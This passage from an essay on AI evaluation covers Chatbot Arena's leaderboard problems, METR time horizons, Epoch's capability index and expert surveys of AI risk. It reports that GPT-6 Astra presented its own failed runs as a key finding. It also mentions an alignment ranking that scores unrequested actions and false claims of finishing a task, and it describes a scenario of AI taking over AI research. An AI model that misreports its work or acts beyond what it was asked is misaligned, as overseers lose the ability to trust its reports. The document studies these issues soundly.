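Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. Single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. More appearances brought more free data, because a company that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to it. Those questions help the company prepare for later ones, since some are repeated. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January.

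Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data to estimate how much such data could help. On 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as judge, their win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, so the gain seems specific to the kind of question Arena users ask.

Finally, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model withdrawn during that period could not improve its score by answering the later ones well. Arena dropped open models slightly more often than proprietary ones (88–89% versus 80%).

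### How choosing the best score raises a rating

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1400, and each receives 1,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. The standard error of each measured rating is about

174 × 2/√1000 ≈ 11 points.

The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value. If the company publishes only that score, it can expect a rating of about 1422. A competitor that enters a single model with a true rating of 1410 will then usually rank lower even though its model is better, which is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

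The advantage shrinks if the published variant keeps collecting votes. The expected excess is about 11 points after 1,000 more votes and about two after 9,000 more.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a gap this size is not statistically unusual, but it shows that chance alone can move a model several places.

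### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In the launch text, which Willison's *llama 4* reproduces, Meta credited an "experimental chat version" with 1417 points on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version people could download was a different model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

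LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. It said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the standard version 15th of 101 at the time on Epoch's index of test results, which covers a different set of models.

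Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places. In Cohere's experiment, four models fit into a gap of 17 points. At that spacing, 22 points of luck would move a model perhaps five or six places. Most of the difference probably came from tuning the experimental version to please voters. Meta denied training its models on test questions, which would have been a separate offence. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

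### Style and correctness

The comparisons that LMArena released suggest that some voters rewarded presentation over accuracy. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes users consistently preferring answers that were too long and often wrong. This was one journalist's impression of votes on one unusual model, and the article gives no count of the errors. But it points to a weakness of a test without an answer key, because voters who don't know the answer to their own question may be unable to tell which model got it right.

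Arena offers a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the equation:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γd)).

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted model i's answer is, and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The strengths β then measure how the models would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. The correction can also remove too much, because a longer answer may explain more. It does not correct for confident errors that voters miss.

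The Decoder reports that LMArena considers it a good thing to help models satisfy millions of people. That is reasonable if the ranking is meant to predict which chatbot people will enjoy using, but much less so if people read it as a measure of general ability. The voters also don't represent all users. Singh and colleagues note that they lean towards software developers, and that a released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

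### LMArena's reply and the rules that followed

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes and disputed several of the findings. The table compares this response with Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Objection | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Arena's rules by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies tested many variants privately | Any developer may do so if Arena has capacity | Unchanged, with no fixed limit |
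| Companies could publish only their best score | The effect is small and fades with new votes | Developers can still withdraw a variant; the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes |
| Large companies' models appeared more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | Usually equal chances, with exceptions; the calculation corrects for unequal sampling |
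| Training on Arena data raises scores | The experiment did not use Arena itself | Arena still shares conversations with developers of unreleased models |
| Arena removed models silently | It would mark retired models | A public list of retired models |

LMArena was right to question the size of the selection effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 simulated variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena's simulation of identical models gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, argues that the larger figures include real differences between variants as well as luck, and that a benchmark is partly meant to find the best variant. But the Maverick episode suggests that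 a variant can be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better at anything else.

LMArena was also right about the training experiment. The 500 questions came from Arena, but a model judged the answers. Rankings on those questions normally agree closely with Arena's, though they may not for models trained on similar questions.

The dispute over open models' share was mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% to open-weight models, which people can download but whose developers don't publish everything used to build them. Together, the two categories make up 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

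LMArena's reply on secrecy was weaker. It pointed out that it had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear.

Arena met the critics' demand for openness about removals and reduced the reward for a lucky score. It rejected their two strictest proposals, a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap on private variants (they had suggested three at a time). Its correction for unequal sampling protects the ratings but doesn't give smaller developers more data. Arena also adopted a rule that would have caught Maverick. A developer that wants a score listed before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

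### A company that ranks its customers

Arena has become a business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena makes its money by selling detailed analyses of voters' feedback to AI developers and other companies, a service it introduced in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put Arena's annualized revenue at $100 million by June 2026.

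Some of Arena's customers are thus companies that it ranks. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's original paper, already listed Google and Microsoft among its supporters in the acknowledgments. No public evidence shows that payments have changed anyone's rank, but the arrangement creates a risk of capture. Unlike SPEC, Arena isn't run by the competitors it measures. Outsiders can check it using its published code and the portion of its votes that it chooses to release.

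Arena now also presents itself as a judge of safety. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), quotes Arena's claim that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena's new alignment ranking is based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena earned its reputation by recording which answers people prefer, which is little evidence that it can measure alignment.

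The Arena ranking was still very influential in 2026. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* called it the de facto public leaderboard for leading language models and said it influenced funding and launches. Developers kept entering their new models and buying Arena's analyses. In July, *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026), an article in a Moroccan newspaper, used only the Arena ranking to name the best models.

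Some reporters are more careful, such as IT之家, whose weekly summary *AI大模型周榜* (2026) warns that the rankings reflect preferences rather than absolute ability, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, plus or minus 4. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492, so voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model at most 52% of the time. Ratings based on votes have no maximum score, but like tests that do, they stop separating models once voters like their answers about equally.

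## Task length and combined scores as successors to single tests

In 2025 two research groups introduced measures meant to distinguish between models for longer than any exam or vote could. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expressed a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one scale, so it could add new tests as old ones saturated. Neither scale has an upper limit, but both need tasks hard enough to test the newest models.

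### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

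A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the probability that the model succeeds, α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 1/2. There the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

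Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, and on a logistic curve each doubling divides the odds by the same factor, here two. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 at half an hour and even at one hour. This makes the model's 50% horizon one hour and its 80% horizon 15 minutes. On this curve, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

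Real results vary more from task to task than the curve suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If such a model fails a two-hour task, the user can't count on a second attempt succeeding.

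### How the models outran the tasks

In March 2025 Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR plotted the horizons of leading models released since 2019 against their release dates. The horizon had doubled about every seven months and had reached roughly one hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 7.4 more doublings, or a little over four years at that rate.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time. METR (2026) again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, partly because it kept the old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was about 131 days. At that pace the same 7.4 doublings take less than three years, so a forecaster's choice between the two trends moves the date by more than a year.

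The larger set was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February. It contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that the estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

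These intervals are so wide because the 50% point now lies among the longest tasks, where METR has the least data. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, critics point out that Opus 4.6 passed 94% of the tasks that take people between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes added almost no information. They ask for tasks of 16 hours to five days and wonder why METR hasn't already made them. Cost is one likely reason, since METR would have to pay several professionals for days of work on every task.

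With so little data at the top, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. In March METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added nothing more to the plot for half a year. On 20 November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included a new version of the plot, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks required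 judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still publishes time horizons, but it now also reports how models do on work that an automatic checker can't grade.

### How the plot gained authority

Few charts of AI progress have spread as widely as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the trend to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that shaped climate policy. They credit the plot with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the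 US senator Bernie Sanders.

The plot also became a standard for judging forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its forecast extended METR's trend and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. When METR measured GPT-5 that August, tdo (2025) posted the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Another reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against the scenario.

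Forecasters also used the plot to revise their predictions. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, she thought her prediction was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

Much of the appeal of task length comes from its unit, working time. Most people can picture an afternoon's work more easily than they can interpret a score of 60% on a coding test, though this familiarity also made the number easy to misread. The plot also appealed because it put six years of models on one scale and its publisher didn't sell models.

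### What a twelve-hour horizon means

A twelve-hour horizon in METR's measurements refers to the time a person would need for a task. That person knows little about the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who knows the code well might finish much sooner. Many readers took the figure to mean that a model can work unattended for twelve hours, which the measurements don't show. Models are typically several times faster than the person on the tasks they complete.

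In January 2026 METR published a list of the measure's limitations, written by one of its main authors partly in reply to such readings. Horizons differ between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software. The author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, an employer can't hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty.

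Other critics worried that companies could train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* argued that only 14 of the original tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topic of each was public. A company could raise its models' horizon by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR concedes in its list that developers can train on any task a program can grade, so evaluators have the difficult job of building more realistic tasks than the companies do. Neither argument shows that any company trained its models this way to raise their horizon.

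The choice of tasks has a large effect even if nobody games them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with these results:

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

The time horizons on WeirdML are three to six times longer than METR's, although both sets of tasks involve programming. But the WeirdML horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate for recent models.

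### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

METR's author defends the measure by arguing that the slope of the trend was the most important thing for the project to estimate, and that the exact horizon of any single model mattered much less. If METR's professionals were all half as fast as the best engineers, every task and every horizon would look twice as long as it should, but the doubling time would stay the same.

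*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports him. It accounts for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

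An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would tilt the trend line. Most of METR's longest tasks have no human timings, and METR's author reports a colleague's worry that consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler pointed out that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they should. Testing this requires data METR hasn't released.

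Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on the plot mean equal gains in ability. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' successes and failures, and compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may have required less improvement than it appears to.

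This objection weakens METR's chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of the models' ability without converting them into hours, the result almost matched METR's original plot. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have produced estimates that tracked ability well, even where the hours were wrong. Nobody knows whether that will hold for tasks that take people weeks, since difficulty could flatten out again or rise steeply.

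### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Epoch gave up the convenient unit in order to use tests that nobody had timed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employed two of the five authors, though the code is public. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

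score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs.

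GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical easy benchmark with difficulty 1 and α = 4, the formula predicts scores of 96% for GPT-4o and 99.9% for GPT-5, so the two look nearly equal. On a hard one with difficulty 2.5 and the same α, it predicts 5% and 65%. Because both models took both tests, their scores show how far apart the two difficulties are. That makes it possible to compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

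The formula determines only differences, so Epoch has to choose a scale. The public index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 is thus further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This helps only people who remember using those models, and Ho and colleagues offered a translation into METR's unit:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

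For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives 3.8 minutes, against METR's four. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, against METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Some agreement was to be expected, because Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to METR's data. Even so, they were using one leading measure of AI progress to interpret another.

Translating ECI scores into time horizons is risky beyond the range METR has measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap probably comes from extending the formula too far, and part from the companies' tasks, which are messier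 than METR's and depend more on knowledge of earlier projects. METR had warned about that difference. The comparison is a good reason to distrust predictions about research jobs based on these horizons, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

The ECI also has trouble at the top of its range. If every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the formula can't be used to distinguish a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Scores can also change after publication. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* had it at 166, probably because Epoch had added results and recalculated. Since one model's score can move by two points, a gap of that size between rival models deserves little weight.

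### Anthropic's version and the Artificial Analysis index

Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks to its in-house version of the ECI, and these can easily dominate the result. If a company adds 300 benchmarks to Epoch's 41 and runs its models on all of them, the public ones supply only 12% of the scores. The result would still be called capability, but it would mostly measure the abilities the company chose to test.

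The answers to private tests are less likely to leak into training data, and the company can keep writing harder tests. It can also run all its models under the same conditions, whereas many of the public index's scores come from outside sources that used different software. But outsiders can't recompute the company's result or see which tests affect it most. That became important when the 2026 dispute over pacing set the company's index against pretraining loss.

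People also use such indices to measure the speed of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an assessment by METR and reports that Anthropic's models had gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. This comparison measures the speed of progress only if a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, 110 and 130 at three dates a year apart. Progress was twice as fast in the second year if every point is worth the same, but equally fast in both years if points above 110 are worth half as much. The models rank in the same order either way, so rankings can't settle which reading is right.

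Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of each model's scores:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s is the score on each test and the weights w add up to 1. The firm runs the tests itself, and anyone can follow the arithmetic. But an average makes no allowance for difficulty. If a model scores 95, 60 and 40 on three equally weighted tests, its index is 65. Replace the saturated first test with a new one on which it scores 20, and the index falls to 40, although the model hasn't changed. The ECI would assign the new test a higher difficulty and leave the model roughly where it was.

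Artificial Analysis has made several such replacements in its Intelligence Index and numbers each version. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the coding test LiveCodeBench, and added harder tests, including some of professional work. The best models' scores fell from 73 to about 50. In September, according to Improvado, a marketing-software company, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, while the ECI favoured Astra. In November the leading models tied at 62 at comparable settings. Scores are comparable only within a version, so 73, 50, 53 and 62 can't be read as a history of AI in 2026. SPEC puts the year in the name of each suite so that buyers can see which test produced a score, but people who quote the Intelligence Index often leave out the version.

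### What one number can hide

GPT-6 Astra, which led the ECI but trailed in software engineering, set a record of 170 in mathematics. Ho and colleagues had noticed similar patterns in 2025. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

One number nevertheless predicts most scores well when the models span several years, because GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at nearly everything. It is much less informative among the newest models, which are the ones people usually compare when choosing a model. The ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 capability units of one another, less than half a year's progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Differences in what companies train for can easily matter more than such a small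 overall difference.

Two models with the same ECI score differed by 17 points when Epoch graded their work by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task, although Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the six models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

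Hong and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind from the October round. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Most benchmarks in an index have answers that a program can check, and few of them would reveal that a model had misunderstood its own experiment.

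The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied at 65%, so the 17-point gap opened within a single round of releases. OpenAI's score rose about eight points on the ECI but stayed at 65% on the hand grades. If Epoch used the same tasks and grading both times, the higher ECI score brought no improvement on Epoch's work.

The hand grades have their own bias. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will stay low even as models take over more of its work.

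## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Exams, user votes and time horizons all record what existing models have done. Governments and investors also want to know what AI will be able to do in ten or thirty years and how dangerous it will be. They rely on human judgement for this because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Organisations turn that judgement into numbers in three main ways. Surveys collect researchers' opinions, and readers trust the results because of the researchers' credentials. Forecasting tournaments score predictions against events, which gives participants a track record. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, and they appeal because people who are wrong lose money.

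### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, began a larger series of surveys in 2016, with further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods.

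*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey round, which sought responses from everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone would use such machines.

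Each of the 1,714 people who answered this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, giving the probability that the event happens by year t, and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t).

The headline date is the year in which F, the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%. People usually call it the median, but it may differ from the middle respondent's answer. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

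That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift took little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample of 2023 doesn't seem to explain it, because researchers from the two conferences that AI Impacts had surveyed before answered much like the rest. But for the 32 narrower tasks included in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have had much firmer views about particular tasks than about the general date.

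### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asked 774 other respondents when machines could perform every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. Their date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation. Yet the two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations. These respondents first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the question told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

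Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. The first method produced a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, and the second produced the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts gives the methods equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate, so the much-quoted 2047 combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment with college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had seen example odds of other unlikely events.

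As with METR's time horizons, the trend is more reliable than the level. Even the method that gave later dates in 2023 put the event 34 years away, which is sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. A single date doesn't show this trend, and people who quote one sometimes also get the definition wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND for American policymakers, still give 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey. In one passage they attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to AI Impacts' results. That definition requires AI to match a typical person at most professions, which is a far easier target than AI Impacts' own definition of beating human workers at everything.

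### How the extinction figure spread

AI Impacts also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Smaller groups answered more direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment:

| Cause named in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
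|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row shows another framing effect. The median probability of extinction from advances in AI doubled when the question specified loss of control as the cause, even though one cause can't be more probable than all the possible causes together.

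The higher figure reached a wide audience first. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of more than 700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. They compared this to boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers had warned of a 10% chance of a crash. The claim matches the 2022 answers to the question about losing control, which only 162 people were asked. The 5% figure also spread to other publications, including *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), which lists it in a table of risk assessments alongside a statement by Anthropic and the 2023 open letter in which hundreds of experts and public figures called extinction risk a global priority.

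The figure suits policy arguments for the reason Porter gave for cost-benefit analysis. Officials and campaigners have to defend a personal estimate of the risk, whereas the median of a large survey appears to come from the profession. The median also reduces a wide disagreement to one number. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The median is the right choice for describing a typical researcher's view, but there is a good case for using the mean to pool everyone's beliefs into a single probability. In the first row, the mean is three times the median.

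### Who answers

The commonest objection to these surveys is that 85% of the researchers didn't reply. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Among respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If only 20% of the others would have done so, the share among everyone contacted is

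0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 23%.

That is well below 38%, though it would still be remarkable for nearly a quarter of a profession to hold this opinion about its own work. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this bias by describing the topic vaguely in its invitations. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that people who declined differed from those who took part, and found none large enough to change the results much. But researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

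Surveys that recruit less carefully show how much the choice of respondents can change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate on a nearly identical extinction question was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience answered more than two years later than the researchers, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the tenfold gap.

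Researchers' credentials may also be in the wrong subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who are already worried may read more about safety, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. Grace and colleagues also concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

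In October 2025, AI Impacts said that the results of its 2024 survey round were coming soon. The 2023 results were still circulating. Grace and colleagues' peer-reviewed version of them appeared that same month, two years after the survey, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted their 2047 date when discussing how soon machines might outperform people.

### The standing panel

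In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and combine predictions, launched a faster kind of survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It questions the same people about once a month for three years, so changes in the results can't come from changes in the sample unless members drop out. FRI recruited more than 300 experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's main report, describes LEAP as an attempt to map the full range of views. The project soon reached readers outside the field through an article in *The Economist*, where Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about technology, first learned of it.

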